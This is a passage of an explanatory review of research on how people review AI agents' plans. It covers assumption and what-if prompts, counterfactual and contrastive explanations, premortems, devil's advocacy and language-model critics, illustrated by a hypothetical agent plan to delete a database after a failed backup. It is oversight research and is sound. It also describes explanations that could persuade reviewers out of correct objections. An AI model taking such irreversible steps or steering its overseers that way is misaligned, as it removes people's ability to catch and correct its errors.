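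Dropouts may also have affected the comparison. The researchers assigned participants to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at the same size. The control group ended with 60 people, the assumption group with 45, the what-if group with 50 and the group with both prompts with 59. About a quarter of the assumption group seems to have left early. If those people were the least patient, the rest would have done better even without a prompt. But boredom with the prompts doesn't obviously explain the dropouts, because the group that had to answer both ended with only one person fewer than the control group.

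### What people thought of the prompts

Users' helpfulness ratings for the what-if prompt and the assumption prompt did not differ significantly. The ratings therefore do not support the claim in the paper's summary that users found the what-if prompt more helpful even though the assumption prompt worked better. Users rated the two prompts combined as more helpful than the assumption prompt alone (r = 0.17) or the what-if prompt alone (r = 0.10), though both effects were small. The combination did not make them reliably more accurate than a single prompt did.

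The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who tried each prompt and the version without one. Six liked the assumption prompt best, and four preferred the what-if prompt. Seven thought the assumption prompt helped critical thinking the most, while five chose the what-if prompt. For everyday use, five wanted the assumption prompt, three wanted the what-if prompt, two wanted both, and two wanted neither.

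The interviews better show how a prompt can help. Before the prompt appeared, five of the 12 had concentrated on the draft, and another three had used the plan only for reference. Both prompts led people to go back and examine steps and source material they had skipped. One person had skimmed the draft about the app and didn't know how to start checking it. After the assumption prompt, they noticed that a step seemed to rely on information not in the reviews.

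Part of the benefit may therefore come from making people read the plan at all. An experiment could test this by asking one group an easy question about each step, such as which file it uses. If that group found as many errors as the group that named assumptions, naming them would have added nothing.

### Why the assumption prompt may have worked better

Ghosh and colleagues think assumptions are easier to find than answers to what-if questions because they are already part of each step. To answer a what-if question, people have to imagine a different course of events and trace its effects through the rest of the plan. One interviewee said this took more mental work than they had expected, and another said it interrupted their thinking.

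A simpler explanation is that the wording of the what-if prompt suited none of the three planted errors. It asked people to choose the most critical step and imagine that it failed, which is a question about losing a good step rather than noticing a bad one. Nobody could choose the missing step in the council task, because it was not on the list. Few people would call an irrelevant step critical. And if someone chose the instruction to emphasise positive reviews, imagining its failure might only have persuaded them that the report needed it.

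The assumption prompt may also have given the answer away. In the app task, one of the two options for the faulty step mentioned a balanced view of positives and negatives, which the plan lacked. In the council task, an option for the last step was that action items are not the focus of executive awareness, and action items were what the plan had left out. Anyone who opened those steps got a hint that the what-if group did not.

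So the assumption prompt was partly a counterfactual supplied by a machine. It also let people tick a box, while the what-if prompt made them write, and it dealt with single steps instead of the whole plan. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it doesn't establish Ghosh and colleagues' interpretation that analysing arguments is a better way to review plans than testing hypotheses. In fact, when people described how the prompts had influenced them, the assumption group most often showed signs of testing hypotheses, and the what-if group most often showed signs of analysing arguments.

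Hints like these could be useful, because a reviewer who knows nothing about backups will not think of a failed one but may recognise the danger when it appears in a list. However, the model that writes the list may have the same blind spots as the agent. In this experiment, GPT-4o wrote its hints after the researchers had told it which type of error to put in the plan, whereas nobody knows where the error is in a real plan. Generated options can also contain mistakes. One for the app task referred to a 300-word limit that the task never mentioned.

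### How reviewing a draft differs from approving an action

People in the experiment saw a finished draft along with the plan, and had already rated both when the prompt appeared. The prompt therefore came too late to prevent them from anchoring on the AI's answer, unlike the designs in the 2021 meal experiment that held back the AI's suggestion. A prompt might do more if it came before any rating. But the draft also gave people evidence that a plan alone would not, because its positive account of the app contradicted many of the reviews on the same screen.

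The task and its source material also contained everything people needed to find the errors, whereas the failed backup is recorded in a log on another server. An assumption prompt can make the reviewer wonder whether the backup worked, but they still have to check the log.

Nothing irreversible happened if a participant missed an error. Someone about to delete customer records may read more carefully even without the prompt, which would leave less for it to improve. They may also be in a hurry and read less carefully, which would leave more.

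Each type of error appeared in only one task, so the experiment cannot show which prompt is best for which error. The researchers listed steps in the wrong order as a type of error, but none of the five plans contained it. A what-if prompt may be best at exposing this error.

Another limitation is that the scoring counted only the planted errors, but drafts by a language model may contain others. For example, the council draft stated that the vote was unanimous, which is not in the minutes. A careful reader who objected to this but overlooked the missing action items would have received no credit. Also, three of the five plans were faulty, a much higher share than most reviewers would face at work.

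### Counterfactuals supplied by a machine

In computer science, a counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change for a model to give a different output. For a model that predicts house prices, the explanation might be that the predicted price would have been higher if the house had ten more square metres. An algorithm finds these explanations by searching for a similar case on the other side of a chosen threshold. People often explain things by comparison in daily life, so many researchers expected counterfactual explanations to be easy to use.

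Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, studied 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI's predictions. Each person received either no explanation, a score for the importance of each feature, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range of values.

| Task | Single value compared with no explanation | Range compared with no explanation |
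|---|---|---|
| Estimate the price after seeing the AI's prediction | No significant difference (p = 0.079) | More accurate (p < 0.05) |
| Guess what the AI would predict | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choose whether to use the AI's estimate or one's own | No significant difference | Chose the AI more often (p < 0.01) |

Several earlier studies found that single-value counterfactuals helped people understand a model, though others did not. Röber and colleagues could not confirm the benefit. People shown ranges outperformed only those given no explanation, although the paper describes ranges as clearly superior. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in their effect on price estimates.

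The greater use of the AI was probably sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but it doesn't show that they chose the AI in the right cases. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, people with ranges chose the AI no more often than anyone else. Earlier research had more consistently found that people say they like counterfactual explanations and find them useful. Röber and colleagues cite a review that found only 7% of papers proposing new ways to generate these explanations had tested them on users.

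A range could still be useful in the database plan if it replaces a vague claim that the backup is complete with a number the reviewer can check. Suppose the old database holds 40 gigabytes and normally produces a backup of 18 to 20. The plan could state, "I would propose deleting the old database only if the backup file is between 18 and 20 gigabytes." A reviewer who sees a file size of 9 gigabytes beside this sentence has good reason to stop the deletion.

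But such a sentence, when written by an agent based on a language model, is only a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. The agent might have proposed the deletion whatever the size of the file. Software could check this by giving the agent the same task with a smaller backup and seeing whether step 6 disappears from the plan. If the software can also compare the file's size with the range, it should block the deletion itself when the size falls outside it.

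### Explaining the difference from the user's likely answer

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for the AI's answer rather than another one, which researchers call the foil, while an ordinary explanation just gives the reasons for the answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts the foil, so that the explanation can address the mistake a person is likely to make.

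In their system, one model chooses an answer and another predicts what an average person would choose. A third component finds how the two answers differ, and a language model turns those differences into a short explanation. The researchers tested it on 628 people who had to recommend exercises. One group had no AI and another had ordinary explanations. The other three had contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's answer with the predicted human answer, a random answer or the person's own first answer.

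People who saw explanations with a predicted foil became significantly better at the task on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. Asking people for their own answer first did not further improve learning or accuracy, and it left them feeling less competent and less independent than when the system predicted their answer. Predicted foils seemed to teach people more than random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, so the benefit may come largely from making any comparison. The researchers measured learning only over a short period.

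Better skills could help a reviewer in the long run, especially one who doesn't yet know what a database move needs, but a reviewer can learn from an explanation and still miss a bad plan. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer and against the person's, which helps when the AI is right. For step 6, the system might correctly predict that a cautious administrator would keep the old database for a month. It could then talk the reviewer out of this correct objection by explaining that deleting the database now saves storage costs and that last night's backup already protects the data.

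A safer contrast would cover both possibilities: "If the backup is complete, keeping the old database means paying for a month of storage. If it is not, deleting the old database leaves one copy of the data." This shows that the decision depends on the backup, without favouring either choice.

### Explanations framed as questions

Designers can also turn an explanation into a question. "The backup is complete, so the old database is no longer needed" becomes "If the backup is complete, is the old database still needed?" The reviewer then has to draw the conclusion, and the word "if" may make them notice the condition. Buçinca and colleagues list explanations framed as questions among techniques meant to make people think more carefully about AI advice. Many of these techniques have shown promise, but they often take longer or are less pleasant than a plain recommendation with an explanation.

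Research on novice programmers gives some support for leading people through a problem in this way. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which the most effective technique took learners through the intermediate steps before revealing the AI's code. But those learners were acquiring a skill, and a designer can ask for more effort from a student than from someone with a queue of plans to review.

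Questions can mislead reviewers, just as statements can. An agent that wrongly believes the backup is complete might ask, "Since we have a complete backup, what would we gain by keeping the old database?" This invites the reviewer to think, but it treats the false claim as a premise. The designer should write the questions, or choose them from a fixed list, so that they do not depend on what the agent believes. The what-if prompt in the experiment on AI plans met this condition because its wording was the same for every task.

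### Both prompts for the database plan

For step 6, an assumption prompt could read:

> Step 6 deletes the old database. Complete the sentence: "This is safe only if..." Which record shows that this is true?

The second question stops the reviewer from copying the plan's claim about the backup. Naming the backup log as the record leads them to where the error is visible.

A what-if prompt could read:

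> Suppose the copy in step 3 stops halfway and reports no error. Which later step would reveal this? What could we restore the data from after step 6?

Here the designer chooses the change, which avoids the main weakness of asking people to pick the most critical step. The reviewer still has to work out what follows. In the original plan, the row count in step 4 would reveal a half-finished copy. If that step were missing, the reviewer would find that nothing prevents the original from being deleted when the copy is incomplete.

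The table shows which errors each prompt seems likely to expose. These are predictions, since no experiment has compared the prompts on each type of error.

| Error in the plan | Assumption prompt | What-if prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Step 6 relies on a failed backup | Good chance, if the reviewer opens the backup log | Some chance, because the second question leads to the backup |
| The row count is missing | Some chance, if the prompt asks what step 5 takes for granted about the copy | Good chance, because no step would reveal a half-finished copy |
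| The copy starts before the old database becomes read-only | Some chance, if the reviewer thinks of customers changing records | Good chance, if the question is "what happens to a change that a customer makes during the copy?" |
| The plan removes unused accounts | Little chance, because the step's assumptions may all be true | Good chance, if the question is "would the move still succeed without this step?" |

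The right-hand column needs three questions, and asking all of them about every step would soon tire the reviewer. A six-step plan would require 18 answers, most of them "no impact". A designer could limit the question about a half-finished step to steps where the agent copies or changes data, and the question about leaving a step out to steps where the agent deletes something the user did not mention.

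The what-if question about the copy should come when the reviewer approves the plan. The assumption prompt for step 6 should come just before the deletion, when the reviewer can check the answer against the log and the row counts.

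## Running a premortem or appointing a devil's advocate

In a premortem, people suppose that the whole plan has already failed and write down why. A what-if prompt covers the failure of one chosen step, but in a premortem nobody has to guess which step to suspect, so it could expose a missing step as well as a bad one. A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, whatever that person thinks of it. Both methods are forms of red-teaming, a structured attempt to find how a plan would fail before anyone carries it out. Nearly all the evidence on them comes from plans written by people.

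### The premortem step by step

The psychologist Gary Klein made the exercise popular among managers. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes it as follows:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves.
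4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the shared list contains them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein's main argument for the premortem is that people who see a weakness in a plan often keep quiet, and the exercise makes criticism part of their job. In one session, on software for planning military air campaigns, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a faster method they had been reluctant to mention. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organisation MITRE, recalls a workshop where Klein gave people time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events.

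Someone who reviews an agent's plan alone has no colleagues to offend, so most of this benefit disappears. A premortem may still help if assuming the plan has failed and explaining why brings more causes to mind than asking whether it might fail.

### What the 30% figure measured

Klein took that idea from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's article says instead that they found that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, an error Collins corrects in *The premortem*, a short review of the evidence.

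*A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats Klein's mistaken version for designers of AI systems. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a pre mortem* changes it further, to a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes.

Listing 30% more reasons raises the chance of finding the plan's real fault by less than 30%, even if the extra reasons are as good as the others. Suppose each reason independently has a 5% chance of naming the fault. A list of ten reasons would include it about 40% of the time, and a list of 13 about 49%. If the extra three are far-fetched, the chance stays near 40% and the reviewer has three more false leads to follow.

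### Effects on confidence

Several experiments have tested whether a premortem makes people less sure of a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students judged a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. By Collins's account, confidence fell most after a premortem, about twice as much as when students listed pros and cons or only cons. When students then wrote solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group.

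In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students. The students considered a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task (p = 0.024).

Lower confidence does not make a plan better or show that the reviewer has found anything wrong with it. In each experiment, everyone judged the same plan. To find out whether a premortem helps reviewers tell good plans from bad ones, researchers would have to use both kinds and see whether confidence falls further on the bad ones. If it falls equally on both, reviewers have only become more willing to reject plans. The later rise in confidence is no more informative, because a student can write down a solution without knowing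 whether it would work.

People's confidence is also a poor guide to how well they oversee AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. The share of defects they caught varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed.

Larger experiments suggest that people may do little about the doubts a premortem raises. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports on 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. A premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But when people had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, those who had done a premortem did no more than the others.

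Gandhi and colleagues also found that a premortem led people to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. A reviewer with the same habit would list power cuts and faulty disks but leave out their own failure to open the backup log. The prompt could ask for at least one cause that somebody could have discovered before approving the plan, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

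### Effects on the plan itself

The best evidence that a premortem produces better reasons comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*. In the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

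Collins reports that the premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and that they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to name the rare, serious risks that planners had missed in the real case behind the scenario. However, the comparison included only about 20 teams, and the scoring rewarded originality. A list that named an ordinary fault, such as an incomplete backup, might have scored badly for creativity.

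Another experiment measured how 52 army cadets carried out their plans. They worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and the standard military method of evaluating a plan for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less inclined to fixate on one approach, and neither planning nor execution took longer. *Premortem light* reports the same pattern for teams that used a short premortem in half of their challenges, and adds that their plans were better. The two sets of exercises are so similar that they may overlap, so the second result may not be independent confirmation. The cadets also wrote the plans themselves, whereas someone reviewing an agent's plan may not know why the agent chose a step.

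The evidence is less clear that assuming certain failure is what makes a premortem helpful. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem gave no more reasons for failure or solutions than those who described a worst case, although the kinds of reasons differed. In another experiment, where 82 people judged a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem did produce more reasons. A designer who finds the story of a failed project too theatrical could probably ask reviewers to describe the worst case instead without losing much.

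EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* reviewed 39 full premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear site. They took about three hours each and identified an average of 32 risks, with a range from 11 to 60. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the Department of Energy, puts the meeting time for projects at 5.5 minutes per risk, which amounts to 55 minutes of staff time with ten people in the room.

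In the EFCOG study, 313 of the 425 risks on the projects' formal risk lists (74%) came from premortems. The other 26% came from later reviews that went through each project activity by activity, and about the same proportion of these were serious. A premortem is therefore a poor substitute for checking the steps one by one. The study had no control group and does not report how many of the risks came true.

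### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

Research on appointed critics usually compares three ways of running a group. With devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposed plan. With dialectical inquiry, someone also proposes a rival plan based on different assumptions, and the group debates the two. With consensus, the group talks until it agrees. For the database move, a devil's advocate would argue that step 6 is reckless. Dialectical inquiry would require a second plan, such as keeping the old database for a month on the assumption that backups often fail.

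Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than groups using consensus. Dialectical inquiry did best on assumptions. People in the consensus groups were more satisfied, however. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that only the groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did better than their average member working alone.

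Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, though the groups took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions and more satisfaction than either alternative. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found clearer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry.

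*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations favour dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, in groups without a real leader. The field studies involved practising managers, but a case study cannot show what the same managers would have decided without the method. The evidence supports using some form of organised disagreement rather than simple consensus, at least on planning tasks, but it is too mixed to show which of the two forms is better.

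A rival plan can reveal a missing step, such as counting the rows, when only one of the two plans includes it. But a rival plan takes much longer to prepare than a list of objections.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is playing a part. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay the victim of an injury. Each participant favoured a low sum and saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups nobody disagreed. In others one member argued for a high sum, using the same arguments either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

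People who faced sincere dissent had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the other experiment, which tested three versions of the role. The group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know. Participants then suggested solutions to a management problem. Sincere dissent improved the number and quality of the solutions. None of the three versions improved either, so being asked to play the role removed the benefit even when the group knew that the advocate agreed with the position.

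Nemeth suggests that people do not take a role-player's conviction seriously, and know they cannot change the mind of someone who is acting. There is also good reason to discount an assigned objection. A sincere colleague's objection is evidence about this plan because the colleague accepts some others, whereas an appointed advocate, or an AI model with the same instruction, objects to every plan. Only the content of an assigned objection can therefore help. If the advocate reports that the backup file is half its usual size, the group should still act on it.

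These experiments measured thoughts and solutions on two tasks that had no correct answer, so they do not show that sincere dissent leads a group to reject more bad plans and fewer good ones. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) comes closer to what a reviewer does, because it measured which information people looked for. Its participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for supporting information than groups that used a devil's advocate.

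A devil's advocate may still help where real disagreement exists. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups with both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate were less likely to do so. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, recommends giving roles to people with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. For step 6, that would mean inviting the person who runs the backups.

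### A procedure for one reviewer

A premortem produces reasons for failure whether the plan is good or bad, because the instructions state that it failed. A reviewer who rejected every plan with a plausible list would reject nearly all of them. The list helps separate good plans from bad ones only if it leads to checks that come out differently for the two. An interface for one reviewer could work like this:

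1. It shows the plan and the evidence, with the approve button disabled. It does not ask for a verdict yet, since people who have taken a position tend to defend it.
2. It states the failure as a fact: "It is a month from now. The move has failed and customer data is missing. What happened?"
3. The reviewer writes one cause per line, including at least one that somebody could have discovered in advance.
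4. For each cause, the reviewer chooses a change to the plan, a check or a recorded acceptance.
5. The reviewer can approve the plan when every cause has one of these outcomes. Any step that depends on a check stays blocked until the result arrives.

The reviewer stops writing after three minutes, in line with the "few minutes" in Klein's version, or earlier if 30 seconds pass without a new cause. The interface should not demand a fixed number of causes, because students in the experiment by Sanna and colleagues struggled to find ten and took this as a sign that few existed. If a cause leads to a change, the reviewer gets one more round on the revised plan, since people in He and colleagues' study often made good plans worse by editing them. After that, the exercise ends. A reviewer who can't think of any way an irreversible step could fail should pass it to a colleague who knows the subject.

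The table shows what the outcomes might look like for the database plan.

| Cause the reviewer writes | Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The copy was damaged and the backup was incomplete | Check | Step 6 waits until someone restores the backup on a test server and the row counts match |
| The row counts matched, but some addresses were garbled | Change | The agent adds a comparison of the records' contents after step 4 |
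| The new server lost power for an hour | Acceptance | The system records who accepted the risk and why |

Each check needs a result that would stop the plan. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Similarly, a reviewer told to "look at the backup" might only confirm that a file exists.

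Letting reviewers accept a risk on the record keeps the exercise from turning into an attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems on government strategy, warn that participants can weaken a plan or prolong the process, and that a plan with very little risk may have little benefit. But they also kept no written record because they feared leaks. A company with similar worries could delete the list of causes and keep only the changes, checks and accepted risks, though it would lose some evidence about how its reviewers think. No reviewer acting alone should be able to accept the risk of permanently losing customer data.

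The failure the designer describes will influence what people find. "Customer data is missing" draws attention to the backup and the order of the steps, while "Customers complain that we closed their accounts" draws attention to an irrelevant step. A third version could be that every step of the plan was right but the result was still wrong. In He and colleagues' study, 235 of 717 tasks ended in a wrong result although the plan had received the top rating, so some checks have to take place while the agent is working.

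### A procedure for a group

Group review is worth the staff time only for a few expensive plans. Five people who meet for half an hour use two and a half hours of staff time, and how much they add is uncertain. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group, but with only 43 students they could have missed one. In the experiment with 82 people, however, groups produced more solutions than individuals.

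The group should include people who know different parts of the work and, as EFCOG recommends, a "wild card" from outside the project. They could proceed as follows:

1. Everyone reads the plan and writes causes of failure in silence. EFCOG allows up to 20 minutes and moves on when fewer than 20% of the team are writing at the same time. In a group of five, that means when nobody is writing.
2. Each person reads out one cause in turn until the list is complete.
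3. Before any discussion, each person privately records whether they would approve the plan.
4. If the verdicts differ, someone who would reject the plan explains why, and someone who would approve it responds. If the verdicts agree, the group asks whose knowledge is missing.
5. Each person marks the three causes that worry them most. The group starts with those and gives every cause on the list a change, a check or a recorded acceptance, with a named person responsible for it.

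The private verdicts reveal sincere dissent that a show of hands might hide. This step is based on the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous opinions over several rounds. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites a review in which Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of individual judgments in 12 of 14 studies.

Discussion can also weaken the influence of the person who knows most. Collins describes an experiment in which groups of five students forecast a campus shop's sales. Debating why the average estimate might be too high or too low reduced the error by 1.3%. Letting each group choose its best member to decide reduced the error by 7.5%, and would have reduced it further if the chosen members had not moved towards the average after the discussion. The experiment was small, but it supports giving the backup administrator a veto over step 6 instead of one vote in five.

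### Which parts have been tested on AI plans

| Part of the procedure | Evidence from plans written by people | Evidence from plans proposed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine that one step fails | Not tested separately | One experiment, with no reliable benefit |
| Suppose that the whole plan has failed | Lower confidence, and some signs of better plans | None |
| Hear a sincere objection | More balanced thinking and a less one-sided search | None |
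| Stop writing by a fixed rule | Used in practice, without a comparison | None |
| Give every cause an outcome | Used in practice, without a comparison | None |

The experiment in the top row, Ghosh and colleagues' test of the what-if prompt, is the closest researchers have come to trying a premortem on AI plans. However, the prompt asked about one listed step instead of the whole plan, and the plan stayed the same whatever people wrote. The poor result is a reason to be cautious about asking people to imagine failures, but it does not show how well a premortem would work.

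The rule that every cause needs an outcome seems workable with people. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), ten teams found an average of 17.8 reasons why their projects might fail and 16.7 ways to reduce the risks. Those teams knew their projects well and had a year to act on what they found. A reviewer who has just seen an agent's plan may struggle to suggest a useful check, and could be tempted to ask the agent for both the causes and the remedies. The evidence for doing so is discouraging so far. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a prompt that included a premortem did not measurably improve language models' forecasts.

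## Using a model to criticise the plan

A reviewer who works alone can use a model critic, an AI system that argues against a plan or lists its faults. It works in seconds and doesn't tire. With access to the company's servers, it could also open the backup log that the reviewer of step 6 is unlikely to read. But it can invent a fault, repeat the agent's mistake, or argue so persuasively that the reviewer rejects a good plan.

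### What the critic attacks and when it objects

If the critic always argues against the agent's plan, it gives reviewers only reasons to reject, so it may make them stricter without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The critic can instead argue against the reviewer's own verdict, so that someone about to approve step 6 reads the case against deletion, and someone about to reject a sound plan reads the case for it. However, the reviewer has to give a verdict first and may then defend it.

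A model used as a critic can object to every plan or only when it finds a fault. If it always objects, as a person appointed devil's advocate does, the fact that it objected is no evidence that the plan is faulty. If it can also report that it found no fault, that report is useful evidence that the plan is sound, but reviewers may treat it as proof.

The designer can use the agent's own model as the critic or pay for a different one. A critic that uses the agent's model may make the same factual errors.

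The designer must also decide what counts as an objection. A model could write "Deleting the old database so soon is reckless" whether the backup had worked or failed. "Last night's backup file is 9 gigabytes, and the previous ten were 18 to 20" is a more useful objection, because it would be false if the backup had succeeded and a reviewer can check it against the log in seconds.

### A devil's advocate in group decisions

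Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested critics with both kinds of target. Groups of two or three people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and could then revise their own prediction. The majority's prediction became the group's decision.

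The researchers had trained the AI on data that excluded Black defendants with few earlier offences, so it did especially badly on them. It was correct in about 56% of all the cases in the pool.

The study included 350 people in 120 groups. In 96 of the groups, a devil's advocate based on the language model GPT-3.5 challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. The other 24 groups had no devil's advocate. The static version posted three short criticisms at the start. The interactive version joined the chat and replied to people whose reasoning supported the prediction it was challenging.

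| Devil's advocate | Groups | Accuracy compared with no devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the AI, interactive | 28 | Higher by 0.135 standard deviations (95% CI 0.002 to 0.269) |
| Challenges the AI, static | 28 | No significant difference |
| Challenges the majority, interactive | 17 | No significant difference |
| Challenges the majority, static | 23 | No significant difference |

The gain in the first row is at most about seven percentage points. The evidence for it is also weak (p = 0.047), because the researchers compared four designs on three measures, and one such result in 12 could easily be chance. No design significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions, and reducing it is the main reason to have a critic. The gain came mostly from defendants like those in the AI's training data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the critic might do better on other defendants if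 it were told what the training data had left out. In plan review, the equivalent would be to tell the critic which systems the agent could not see.

The experiment also favoured a critic of the AI, because the AI was wrong 44% of the time and someone who challenged every prediction would often be right. If only 2% of an agent's plans were bad, a critic who challenged every plan would nearly always be arguing against a good one.

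People in the groups with the most accurate design rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people in groups without a devil's advocate did (3.8 against 4.4 out of five). The researchers suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Sometimes the devil's advocate repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had, and people stopped answering it.

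### Recommender, analyst or devil's advocate

A critic of the user's own view did worse in Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*. They had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People could do this with about 80% accuracy alone. They answered first, received help from an AI and then gave a final answer. The AI played one of three roles:

- **Recommender:** it named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
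- **Analyst:** it highlighted the words for and against every category and marked the two most likely.
- **Devil's advocate:** it highlighted only the words that counted against the person's answer and pointed to an alternative, even when the AI's own prediction matched that answer.

For each role, some people had an AI that was right on 90% of the items and others had one that was right on 65%. The researchers told people which one they had.

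| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Highest with the recommender | Highest with the analyst, but significantly so only against the devil's advocate |
| Overreliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyst | Lower with the analyst and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Underreliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

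Ma and colleagues conclude that a devil's advocate reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, and suggest it for high-risk decisions. The evidence that it reduces overreliance is weaker than it looks. The AI was right on 90% of the 20 news items, so the overreliance figures in the middle column rest on the two it got wrong. People with the analyst or the devil's advocate also never saw the AI's prediction presented as a recommendation. Their "overreliance" is how often they were wrong on the items the AI got wrong, and they may have made fewer such errors partly because nobody had shown them the wrong answer.

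A plan is a recommendation, and the reviewer always sees it. If most of an agent's plans are good, the 90% accuracy condition is the closer match to plan review. In that condition, people did better with a plain recommendation than with a devil's advocate that objected to every answer. People were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy.

### Critics in groups with a junior member

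In a group, a critic may help by making it easier for people to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could award the junior a bonus, and the instructions led them to favour a safe option while the junior favoured a bold one. The groups made one decision without AI and one in which GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages.

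With the AI, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 out of seven. Juniors' sense that they could safely disagree rose only from 3.7 to 4.1, an increase that could be due to chance. In interviews, one junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy if the outcome would be the same anyway. One senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

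*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study that tried to give juniors more protection. Some juniors could send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. These juniors took part more but felt less safe (3.2 out of seven, compared with 4.3 without AI). The researchers warn that relaying objections this way can lead a group to discount or overlook human dissent. Across the study, groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time.

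The study had 96 participants, but it probably includes the 48 from 2025 and so isn't an independent confirmation, because the juniors' average with AI counterarguments is the same in both papers to two decimal places. Neither study's task had a correct answer, so the studies cannot show whether the critic improved decisions. If the most junior member of a review group runs the backups and objects to step 6, the group needs to know who raised the objection, because that person's knowledge gives it weight.

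### Short critiques beside each suggestion

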